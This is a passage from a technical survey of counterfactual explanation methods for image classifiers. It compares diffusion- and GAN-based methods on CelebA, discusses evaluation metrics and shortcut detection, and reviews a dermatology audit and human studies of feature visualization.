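When Vandenhende and colleagues added the matching rule without the extra distractors, the number of swaps rose from 5.5 to 6.8, because the program had to pass over swaps that changed the target probability more. The combined figures don't show this increase. The second network never affects the classifier's output for a given swap, which is why they consider the explanations faithful, but it does influence which swaps people see. If a classifier responds more to legs in place of a head than to a different beak, the older method is more likely to show this.

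### Moving along the weights of an invertible network

Most classifiers discard information when they compute an embedding, so nobody can turn a changed embedding back into a picture. An invertible network keeps all the information, so running it backwards recovers the image exactly. If the last step of such a classifier is a weighted sum, one can calculate a counterfactual directly.

Let $z$ be the embedding of the image and $s = w \cdot z + b$ its score, where a positive score means "smiling". Adding $\alpha$ times the weight vector to the embedding gives

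$$s' = w \cdot (z + \alpha w) + b = s + \alpha\,(w \cdot w)$$

Suppose $w \cdot w = 4$ and the face has a score of −1.2, so the label is "not smiling". Raising the score to +0.8 means adding 2.0, which requires $\alpha = 2.0/4 = 0.5$. The program adds $0.5w$ to the embedding and runs the network backwards to produce the picture. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the score would be 0, on the boundary between the labels. Larger values exaggerate the smile.

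Moving along $w$ is also the shortest way to reach a given score. The vector $w$ has length 2 here, so the step of $0.5w$ has length 1. A step at an angle of 60 degrees to $w$ would have to be twice as long to raise the score by the same amount.

This makes the method very fast and guarantees that the label changes, apart from rounding errors. The picture may still be poor, because a short step in the embedding can produce large or unnatural changes in the pixels. The method also works only if the classifier is itself invertible, so it can't explain a ResNet-50. Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, which Bender and colleagues discuss, can explain an ordinary classifier by using a separate invertible model as the generative prior. The score is then no longer a weighted sum of the numbers being changed, so the program has to search step by step. The Two4Two study, covered later, tested counterfactuals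 from an invertible network on people.

### Editing the input of a generator

To edit a photograph with a generative adversarial network, a program must first find the latent, the input numbers from which the generator reproduces the photograph. It then changes the latent until the classifier gives the generated image the target label.

Progressive exaggeration trains a generator to alter a photograph so that the classifier gives a requested output, such as an 80% probability of "smiling". Training penalises pictures that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as artificial, pictures for which the classifier's output differs from the requested one, and pictures that do not return to the original when the change is reversed. After training, one can request 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in turn. Viewers can then see what becomes more pronounced as the probability rises, which is easier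 than comparing two nearly identical faces.

The drawback is that a latent rarely captures everything in a photograph, so the picture can change before any editing begins. Jeanneret and colleagues compared published results on CelebA, about 200,000 face photographs labelled with 40 attributes. For the attribute "smile", progressive exaggeration had an FID of 35.8 (lower is better), against 3.17 for their own diffusion method. A face-recognition network matched 85.3% of progressive exaggeration's counterfactuals to the person in the original photograph, against 98.3% for the diffusion method.

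### Guided diffusion

Jeanneret and colleagues' method, DiME, keeps more of the photograph because it only partly covers it with noise. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of a 200-step process, which removes fine detail but leaves the coarse layout.
2. Give the classifier a clean version of the current picture (at the start, the photograph itself) and compute the gradient of the penalties.
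3. Remove a little noise and shift the picture in the direction that lowers the penalties.
4. Produce a new clean version by removing the remaining noise without guidance, and return to step 2.
5. When no noise is left, check the label. If it has not changed, start again with a larger $\lambda_c$.

DiME tries 8, 10 and 15 for $\lambda_c$ and counts the image as a failure if none of them works.

DiME needs the clean versions because the classifier was trained on clean photographs and gives poor guidance on noisy ones. On a small test set, DiME changed 97.9% of the labels. This fell to 19.7% when Jeanneret and colleagues gave the classifier the noisy picture instead, and to 70.0% when they used the gradient for the original photograph at every step.

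The clean versions also make DiME slow. The 60 guided steps require 60 runs of the diffusion model, and the clean versions require another 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770. The total of 1,830 is in line with the figure of about 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report for one explanation.

FastDiME, which Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, developed, estimates the clean picture in one step. If $a$ is the share of the signal that remains and $\epsilon$ the noise, a noisy pixel has the value $z = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$. The diffusion model predicts the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, and solving for the pixel gives

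$$\hat x = \frac{z - \sqrt{1-a}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a}}$$

For example, a pixel of 0.5 with $a = 0.64$ and noise of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the model predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the original pixel is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575, close to the true value of 0.5. These estimates are blurred in the early steps but still useful for guidance.

FastDiME also limits where the picture can change. In the second half of the run, it compares the estimate with the original, marks the areas that differ most, and restores everything else. On one graphics card, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes to process 1,000 faces, while FastDiME took 46 minutes. The paper's 20-fold speed-up is for FastDiME without the restriction, which took 36 minutes.

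A competing method, ACE, starts from an adversarial attack and passes its gradient through a diffusion model, so the changes become visible features instead of speckle. It then restores the original pixels wherever the picture changed little. Weng and colleagues point out that the classifier does not guide this last step, so its prediction can change back. ACE took 2 hours and 18 minutes in the same test and needed eight times as much memory as FastDiME.

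Latent diffusion models compress an image, add and remove noise in the compressed version, and decode the result. LDCE generates counterfactuals with such a model, so it can use large generators such as Stable Diffusion, which cover far more than faces but take a lot of computation.

### Two diffusion methods from 2026

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier to decide where the picture may change. At every step, it computes the gradient of the classification penalty for each pixel and allows changes only where the gradient is strongest. For smiles, it selects the top 5% of pixels and slightly enlarges the selection to form connected areas. FastDiME instead restricts changes based on where the picture has already changed, so it can preserve changes unrelated to the classifier.

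MaskDiME uses a second, smaller mask for the clean picture that it shows the classifier. With a single mask, the classifier's gradient weakened as the picture approached the target class, and the other penalties dominated. The method also multiplies the guidance by eight for CelebA. Without the stronger guidance or the masks, one-step estimation changed only 55.2% of the labels and had an FID of 95.8. Stronger guidance alone changed 100% of the labels but left visible artefacts, with an FID of 15.9. Adding the masks lowered the FID to 0.71.

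*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed amount of noise to a picture and repeatedly adjusts the noisy picture at that level, instead of removing the noise gradually. After each adjustment, a separate model predicts the clean picture in one step. Zeng and colleagues argue that a gradual process is poorly suited to small edits, because changes are hard to confine while there is a lot of noise and hard to make once there is little.

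FiRe builds up an edit over many adjustments, so it keeps an area open for change after first opening it. It also weakens the guidance as the target label becomes more probable. The guidance strength is proportional to $(P - p)/P$, where $p$ is the label's current probability and $P$ is the probability at which the program stops. With $P = 0.8$, guidance at $p = 0.6$ is half as strong as at $p = 0.4$. Zeng and colleagues report that FiRe generated 1,000 smile counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time, and had the lowest FID of the methods they compared.

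### Comparing results on shared benchmarks

The flip rate measures how often a method changes the label. The other measures usually cover only these successes, so a method can score well on them by failing on the difficult images. DiVE, which edits the latents of a different kind of generator, had an FID of 29.4 for smiles, and 97.3% of its counterfactuals still showed the same person, but Jeanneret and colleagues found that it had changed only 44.6% of the labels. When they ran it for longer, the flip rate rose to 92.0%, but the FID worsened to 36.8 and the share showing the same person fell to 73.4%.

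The table compares diffusion methods on CelebA's "smile" attribute. Face similarity is the average similarity between a face-recognition network's embeddings of the original and the counterfactual, with a maximum of 1. "Attributes changed" is the number of the 40 attributes that differ between the two images, according to another classifier. The RCSB method chooses the region to edit in advance.

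| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID | Split FID | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 0.73 | 3.72 | 3.17 | 4.89 | 2.30 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 0.87 | 2.94 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 1.73 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 0.76 | 3.12 | 4.18 | 6.13 | 1.91 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 0.91 | 2.24 | 2.98 | 4.79 | 2.78 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.41 |

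These rows are reasonably comparable because DiME, ACE, FastDiME and MaskDiME explain the same DenseNet-121 classifier and use the same trained diffusion model. However, Guo and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier papers. Flip rates near 100% no longer distinguish the methods.

The ordinary FID favours methods that change only a small part of the picture, because an unchanged photograph gets a perfect score. The split version avoids this by comparing the counterfactuals of one half of the photographs with the originals of the other half. MaskDiME still has the best split FID, but it is only 33% lower than DiME's, whereas its ordinary FID is 78% lower.

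A counterfactual that changes fewer attributes can reveal less about the classifier. If a classifier uses both the mouth and the cheeks to recognise smiles, a counterfactual that changes both reveals more than one that changes only the mouth, but has a worse count. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore proposed the correlation difference. For each attribute, they calculate its correlation with smiling in the data and the correlation between the changes that the counterfactuals make to that attribute and to smiling. They then add up the absolute differences between the two correlations. RCSB changes the fewest attributes in the table but has the largest correlation difference.

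This measure also has a weakness, because it compares the counterfactuals with the data and not with the classifier. A generator that adds everything that usually accompanies a smile will score well even when the classifier uses only the mouth.

The differences between methods are larger on ImageNet, where Guo and colleagues turned sorrel horses into zebras and zebras into sorrel horses. MaskDiME changed 99.7% of the labels, RCSB 94.7%, LDCE 88.0% and one version of ACE 81.0%. RCSB's images were the most realistic, with an FID of 8.0 against 32.5 for MaskDiME and 84.2 for LDCE. DiME changed none of the labels, but this figure comes from the paper that introduced RCSB, whose researchers may not have tuned a rival method carefully.

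Running times can be compared only within one paper, because they depend on the graphics card. Guo and colleagues found MaskDiME over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, but they used a different card from Weng and colleagues. For the same reason, FiRe's 6.4 minutes can't be compared with FastDiME's 46. Flip rates depend on the classifier. Bender and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 instead of the DenseNet-121, and their version of ACE changed 99.0% of the labels for "smile" but only 51.0% for "blond".

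### What makes a counterfactual good

Bender and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to making counterfactual images realistic and close to the originals. An unrealistic image that shows a classifier's reliance on the background is more useful than a realistic one that hides it. They propose ways to measure fidelity, understandability and sufficiency, three requirements taken from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems.

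A faithful counterfactual should reflect a broad tendency of the classifier rather than a local quirk. Even among realistic images, the score can dip below zero in a tiny region without meaning much. Bender and colleagues therefore check each label change on a second network that imitates the classifier.

Understandability requires a change that people can see and describe. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes may be the smallest edit. Bender and colleagues would prefer a clear change to the mouth that leaves everything else alone. They measure this as sparsity, using the change $\Delta$ in each attribute:

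$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the other } |\Delta|}{\text{largest } |\Delta|}$$

Changes of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83, while four equal changes give 0.

A sufficient explanation needs several different counterfactuals, since a label may depend on more than one feature. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribute changes of two counterfactuals. It is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

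Their method, SCE, addresses all three requirements. It follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier so that it does not get stuck in small dips. After every step, it restores areas that changed little. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks the same change and searches for another. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE found that darkening the hair changed the label, but so did making the face more masculine, for instance by adding a beard, which reveals a bias that the change in hair color alone would not show.

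In one test, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright mark to the corner of CelebA photographs so that the mark correlated with smiling. They trained a ResNet-18 on these photographs.

| Method | Flip rate | Flips confirmed by the imitation | Sparsity | Diversity | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
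| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

DiME changed most of the labels, but the imitation confirmed the change in only 11% of all attempts. A high flip rate can therefore include counterfactuals that depend on quirks of one network, even when the prior is a diffusion model.

The last column gives the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining on corrected data. In this simulation, a program with perfect knowledge of the task inspected the counterfactuals and used them to correct the training data. Bender and colleagues describe this as a reproducible substitute for a study with people. It shows that the images contain useful information, but a program given the right answers can detect changes that people would overlook.

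The fidelity test also favours SCE, which searches on one imitation of the classifier and is then tested on another. A counterfactual may also describe the classifier correctly and still fail the test, if it contains a faint pattern that the classifier responds to but its imitation does not. It is better to read the test as measuring whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier's general behaviour. SCE did worse than ACE on ordinary CelebA photographs, where it changed 81.0% of the smile labels and the imitation confirmed 92.6% of those changes, compared with 99.0% and 98.0% for ACE.

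### People do not make minimal edits

Most methods assume that the best counterfactual is the smallest edit that changes the classifier's decision. Delaney and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* by asking people to make counterfactuals themselves. In both studies, people made larger edits than necessary, and the results resembled prototypes of the other class.

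To turn a handwritten 7 into a 1, a program may erase a few pixels of the horizontal stroke and stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, leaving a figure that could be either digit. A person explaining the difference would probably erase the whole stroke.

The smallest edit shows where the classifier's boundary lies near this image, which a developer may need to know. A larger edit shows more clearly what distinguishes the two classes, but may include changes the classifier did not require. The people in these studies also based their edits on their own idea of the digits or objects, not the classifier's. Their edits show what people consider a good explanation, but not whether such an explanation would help them understand a classifier better.

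Existing methods differ in how far past the decision boundary they move an image. ACE tends to stop soon after crossing it, whereas DiME and FastDiME keep raising the probability of the target label. In Weng and colleagues' results, this probability averaged about 80% for ACE and 90% for the other two. Faces edited by FastDiME had more obvious smiles but were less similar to the originals. A reasonable compromise is to show a series of images from the boundary towards a typical member of the other class.

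### Recognising a bad counterfactual

Side changes, such as a face looking older or having different hair after it loses its smile, are the easiest problem to notice. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, every method they tested changed more than the smile. Subtracting the original from the counterfactual shows where the picture changed, but not which changes mattered. To find out, one can copy the original pixels back into one area at a time and run the classifier again. If the new label remains, the change in that area was unnecessary. The edges of the copied area may also affect the classifier, so blending them helps.

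Some side changes come from the generator. DiME, for example, failed to reproduce the exact shape of pendants and of hands near the face. Running the generator without guidance from the classifier shows which changes it makes on its own. One can also repeat the procedure with an untrained classifier, or with one trained to recognise something else. Changes that appear in all versions give no information about the classifier under study.

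It is harder to detect when a generator adds one feature because it usually occurs with another. Weng and colleagues faced this problem when they removed pacemakers from chest X-rays, because the generator might also have removed signs of heart disease. They reduced the risk by training the classifier that guided the removal only on patients with heart disease, so that it could not confuse the disease with the pacemaker. They also confined the changes to small areas.

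A counterfactual can also be trivial. Bender and colleagues observed that ACE often produced images that were hard to tell from the originals, and a person learns nothing from these even though the label has changed. Other counterfactuals make a visible but obvious change. For example, adding a smile to a face to change a smile classifier's label confirms that the classifier works but reveals little about what else it uses. Requesting several different counterfactuals, as SCE does, is one way to find less obvious ones.

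Finally, the program fails to find a counterfactual for some images. This does not mean that the classifier is certain or that no small change would alter the label. On Bender and colleagues' pictures of squares, ACE changed only 3.4% of the labels, while SCE changed all of them for the same classifier.

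## Drawing conclusions about the whole classifier from local edits

A general claim about a classifier needs a flip rate measured over many photographs. If the counterfactual images for several ski-resort photographs all lack the ski lift, that does not establish that the classifier recognises ski resorts by their lifts. The program may have erased the lifts only because they are easy to erase, and a handful of photographs may not be typical.

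### From one edit to a flip rate

A careful test has five steps:

1. Look through counterfactual images for many photographs and name a change that recurs, such as "the lift disappears".
2. Make that change, and as little else as possible, to a new sample of photographs.
3. Record the flip rate.
4. Make a control edit of equal size to the same photographs, such as erasing a patch of forest as large as the lift, and record its flip rate too.
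5. Break the results down by kind of photograph.

The control is necessary because any edit can leave traces, and the classifier may respond to those instead of the missing lift.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 200 photographs "ski resort". Erasing the lift changes 60 of the labels, while the control edit changes 10, or 5%. The lift therefore matters well beyond the effect of editing as such. But the photographs fall into two groups:

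| Photographs | Number | Labels changed by erasing the lift | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 80 | 55 | 69% |
| Winter | 120 | 5 | 4% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The average of 30% describes neither group. The label usually depends on the lift in summer photographs, but in winter ones the snow is apparently enough, and erasing the lift changes labels about as rarely as the control edit does overall. The average also depends on the mix of photographs. With 20 summer and 180 winter photographs, the same two rates would average about 11%.

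Anyone who divides 200 photographs in enough different ways will find a large difference by chance, so it is best to choose the groups in advance or to confirm the difference on new photographs.

A flip rate also misses changes in score that are too small to change the label. If erasing the lift cuts the score lead of "ski resort" over "mountain" from 6 to 1, the label stays the same, although the lift clearly contributed to the score. Reporting the average change in score as well captures these effects.

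### StylEx

In the first step above, a person has to notice the recurring change. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, which automates the search. It uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network whose images depend on a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible property, such as whether a face has glasses.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to make realistic images without any information about the classifier, so it may leave out details the classifier depends on. StylEx trains the generator together with an encoder that converts a photograph into a latent. The generator learns to rebuild the photograph from this latent and the classifier's output for the photograph. Training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt images, and differences between the classifier's outputs for them.

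A search procedure called AttFind then looks for coordinates that affect the classifier. To explain the label "old", for example, it takes many faces that the classifier labels "young" and proceeds as follows:

1. Raise and lower each style coordinate of each face, and record how much the score for "old" changes.
2. Average the changes over all the faces, and discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
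3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the faces whose score rose by more than a fixed threshold, since this coordinate already explains them.
5. Repeat with the remaining faces until none are left or the list is long enough.

Removing the explained faces helps AttFind find features that matter only for some images. In another invented example, glasses raise the scores of two of four faces by 3, grey eyebrows raise the same two scores by 2.5, and wrinkles raise the other two by 1.5. The averages across all four faces are 1.5, 1.25 and 0.75. AttFind selects glasses first and removes the two faces they affect. On the remaining faces, wrinkles average 1.5 and eyebrows 0, so it selects wrinkles second despite their lower overall average.

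Lang and colleagues compared AttFind with an older rule that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels. With each method, they modified up to ten of the selected coordinates in 1,000 random images and counted how many images changed label.

| Classifier | Older rule, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, StylEx generator |
|---|---|---|---|
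| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The first two columns of results show why to measure a coordinate's effect on the classifier. Both use the same generator, but coordinates that merely differ between young and old faces rarely change the label. Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces but a large difference for retinal images, where the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes.

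These flip rates are for up to ten changes made together, so they don't measure how often a single change is enough. For cats and dogs, changing 94% of the labels took 40 coordinates, and few people would find 40 changes a useful explanation.

People could usually tell the selected changes apart. After seeing two animations of one coordinate, they had to pick out another animation of the same coordinate. They were right 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% with the older method. Other participants described the top coordinate for perceived age in their own words, and all of them used the word "glasses". These results support the claim that people can name the change, which is the first step of the test, but they do not show that people understood the classifier better.

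StylEx can also explain a single image by ranking the coordinates according to their effect on that image. For one face, the top five differed from those with the largest average effect across images. Researchers later applied StylEx to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, according to Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*.

### One direction for a whole data set

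StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, and training it requires access to the classifier's internals. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) proposed a method that needs only the classifier's outputs and a single image. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image by a short code, typically 512 numbers, and a noise pattern that holds the fine details. The code contains most of what a person would describe, such as age or expression.

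The method makes many small random changes to the code of one source image and generates a picture from each changed code. For each picture, it records the classifier's score and how different the picture looks from the source. A small network learns to predict both values from the code. The gradient of this network gives a direction $d$ in which the score should fall quickly while the picture changes little.

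To explain any other image with code $z$, the program generates pictures from

$$z' = z + \alpha d$$

for a range of values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one with the best balance between a low score and a small change. The direction $d$ is the same for every image, but $\alpha$ is not.

A single direction changed 97.2% of the "smile" labels and 96.0% of the age labels on CelebA. On chest X-rays, it changed 91.4% of the labels for lung opacity and 74.7% of those for lung lesions. The choice of source image hardly affected the percentage of labels changed. Across five different source images, the average for age was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

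A direction in the code can change different visible features in different images, so this result doesn't show that the classifier relies on one feature in nearly every image. For example, the same age direction changed the skin and mouth area of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with age. Directions from different source images also changed the same face in different ways, although they changed labels about equally often. Supporting a claim about upper lips would require editing only the upper lip in many photographs.

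The program searches for a suitable step length $\alpha$ for each image, so a flip rate of 96% shows that some step along the direction usually flips the classification, not that a fixed step does. A random direction with the same search over $\alpha$ would be a suitable control.

Sobieski and Biecek used the second derivatives of the small network to find more directions. These are at right angles to one another, so they should change different features. The best three for smiles on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face images, changed 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of the labels. They help find alternatives that a single direction would miss.

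The method also produces a heat map meant to separate the changes that mattered from side effects. In one example, the edit slightly altered a hair clip and the eyes as well as the mouth, and the map highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose. But the formula divides the change in the classifier's score by the change in each pixel, even though all the pixels change at once. Suppose that, over four equal steps, the score falls from 4 to 0, a tooth pixel goes from 0.9 to 0.5, and a hair-clip pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.4. The formula gives both pixels a value of 4, whichever one the classifier uses. Copying the original hair clip back into the picture, as described earlier, is a more reliable check.

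### Comparing flip rates between classifiers

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, give a reason to doubt that flip rates show which classifier relies more on a feature. For example, if erasing the lift changes 60% of one classifier's labels and 40% of another's, the first may not rely more on lifts. They kept a trained network fixed up to the embedding and retrained only the classifier head, the last layer, which turns the embedding into scores. They used the same data and training settings each time and changed only the random starting weights.

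For each embedding, a program then looked for a nearby point with a different label. It moved in small steps towards the second most probable class, and the search failed if it reached a fixed limit on distance or number of steps. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy and the share of successful searches varied between heads.

| Data | Fixed network | Range of accuracy | Range of flip rates |
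|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50 | 1 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits | Vision transformer | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 2 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | Vision transformer and a language network | 2 | 59 |

The effect is large in some cases and small in others. The DINOv2 result is less informative because accuracy varied considerably too.

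The explanation is mostly geometric. For a head that computes weighted sums, the distance from an embedding to the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{|z_a - z_b|}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert}$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the scores and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the weights. Suppose one head gives a score gap of 4 and its weight difference has length 2, so the boundary is 2.0 away. Another head gives a gap of 3 with a weight difference of length 2.5, so the boundary is 1.2 away. Both assign the same label, but a search limited to a distance of 1.5 can succeed only with the second head. When Gemou and colleagues changed how strongly training penalised large weights, the average distance to the boundary shifted, and flip rates fell as the distance grew.

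Besides distance, another factor is how many real images of the target class lie near the embedding, which can cross the boundary and land where there are hardly any. Gemou and colleagues measured this by the distance to the 20th-nearest real example of that class, and found that it helped to predict which searches would succeed.

They conclude that counterfactuals are a brittle tool for auditing models. This holds for flip rates, but the experiment measured how easily labels change, not which visible features change them. Two heads could rely on the same features and still have very different flip rates. The experiment also edited embeddings rather than photographs, so the effect of editing photographs could be larger or smaller.

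Comparisons between classifiers should therefore include the same control edit for each classifier. If the control rates for the 60% and 40% in the example above are 35% and 5%, the lift seems to matter more to the second classifier. Retraining each model's head several times and reporting the range of flip rates would also show whether the difference between two models is larger than the variation between runs of the same model.

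### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Accuracy on held-out images usually doesn't reveal a shortcut, because those images tend to contain it too. Counterfactuals can help, since changing an irrelevant part of the picture should not alter the label.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a smile classifier trained on watermarked faces, similar to the copyright mark in the SCE test described earlier. The watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. One counterfactual for "smiling" made the mouth smile, while another left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder. Delzer and Bender call the first a true counterfactual and the second a false one. Both change the classifier's label,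 but a person would agree with the new label only in the first case.

Feedback accuracy is the share of true counterfactuals. If 30 out of 100 counterfactuals change the mouth and 70 change only the watermark, feedback accuracy is 30%. A low value can reveal a shortcut even when every available test image contains it. However, feedback accuracy also depends on the program that makes the counterfactuals. A program that can't alter watermarks would give a high value even for a classifier that relies on them.

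False counterfactuals can also help repair the classifier. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, an expert reviews the images and gives each false counterfactual its original label. The unsmiling face with a bold watermark is then added to the training data as "not smiling". Such combinations were rare in the original data, so adding them weakens the link between watermark and label. After further training, one can generate new counterfactuals and repeat the process.

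Delzer and Bender found that this method was the most consistently effective of five correction methods when data were scarce and the shortcut was strong. Bender helped develop the method, so a comparison by other researchers would be more convincing.

Ordinary image editing, without a generator, is enough to confirm that a classifier uses a watermark as a shortcut. One can set the watermark to the same strength in every test image and count how many predicted labels change.

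### The dermatology audit

In medicine, naming the recurring change may require an expert. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) combined generated counterfactuals with the judgement of two dermatologists to audit five classifiers of skin lesions. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection came from smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm were based on academic work, and SIIM-ISIC was modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The audit later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* (University of Washington Allen School, *More than skin deep*, 2024).

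The researchers used progressive exaggeration to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labelled benign and one it labelled malignant. They changed the method's training because the original version could also alter features that did not affect the classifier. For each classifier, they trained one generator on a collection of ordinary photographs and another on a collection of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

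The researchers kept an image only if, for all five classifiers, its versions had the intended labels and no obvious flaws. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images. The dermatologists did not know which version was which or which classifier each belonged to. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs.

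The most common difference between the versions, for every classifier, was how dark the lesion's pigmentation was. The malignant version usually had the darker lesion, which agrees with how dermatologists assess melanoma. But for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on, the benign version usually had the darker lesion. The versions also differed in the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and colour.

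What the dermatologists saw in the images is separate from why the classifier might respond to it:

| Difference between the versions | Possible explanation | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A pinker tint, often across the whole image | The classifier responds to lighting or colour balance | Colour shifts applied to 20,260 images |
| Darker surrounding skin in the malignant version | It responds to skin tone, to lighting or camera settings, or to both | The counterfactuals cannot separate these causes |
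| More hair in the benign version of dermoscopic images | Hair indicates where on the body the lesion is | No separate test |
| More or fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin | The spots indicate age or exposure to the sun | No separate test |

The colour test is the strongest part of the audit because it changes one property in a known way and does not need a generator. Making images pinker lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy and raised Scanoma's, which matched the counterfactuals. DeGrave and colleagues could not run similar tests for most other features because no reliable method existed for changing only one of them, such as a lesion's pigment network.

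The test also showed that how often a difference appears is a poor measure of its effect. Dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shifts affected DeepDerm the most. A generator may produce easy changes more often, and experts may miss subtle changes that strongly affect the score.

The finding about darker skin is the most worrying and the least certain. Darker skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it was especially frequent for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which had been trained only on images of light skin. But the darkening sometimes affected all the surrounding skin and sometimes only shadows or the edge of the lesion, so the audit did not prove a direct effect of skin tone. Sensitivity to lighting could still harm patients with dark skin, because many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately.

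Scanoma most closely matched the dermatologists' judgments of which version looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. So a classifier that responds to medically sensible features is not necessarily better at diagnosis. The audit could also miss features that dermatologists cannot see or name, such as the traces of image compression that misled the prototype network described earlier.

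## Can people predict what an internal unit responds to?

Pictures of what activates a unit are useful only if they help people predict how the unit will respond to other images. In the usual test, participants see such pictures for one unit and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more strongly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

### Real photographs against preferred inputs

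Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. They used Inception-V1 and averaged each unit's activation over all positions in the image. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other showed nine that activate it very weakly. The reference images were either real photographs or preferred inputs made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants chose the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned whether they were right.

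In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% of the time with preferred inputs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. When they were right, they were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with preferred inputs. Preferred inputs therefore helped people predict what the units respond to, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, helped more.

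The second experiment also found no significant difference between people who knew convolutional networks well and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% if it was a photograph and 65% if it was a preferred input. Scores tended to be higher when participants saw nine strongly activating images instead of one, and when they also saw weakly activating images.

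Published preferred inputs often come from units that researchers picked because the pictures were easy to understand. In the first experiment, participants scored slightly higher on such units than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Real photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two new images were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units treat natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but the test cannot show whether people have identified what causes an activation, and helping them do so is the main advantage claimed for preferred inputs. In the earlier example of snow that always appears with blue sky, a participant who thinks the unit responds to sky will choose correctly as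 often as one who knows it responds to snow.

### Covering part of the photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. The researchers made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a unit and covered part of each copy with a square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For the snow unit, someone who knew that snow mattered would choose the copy with the sky covered.

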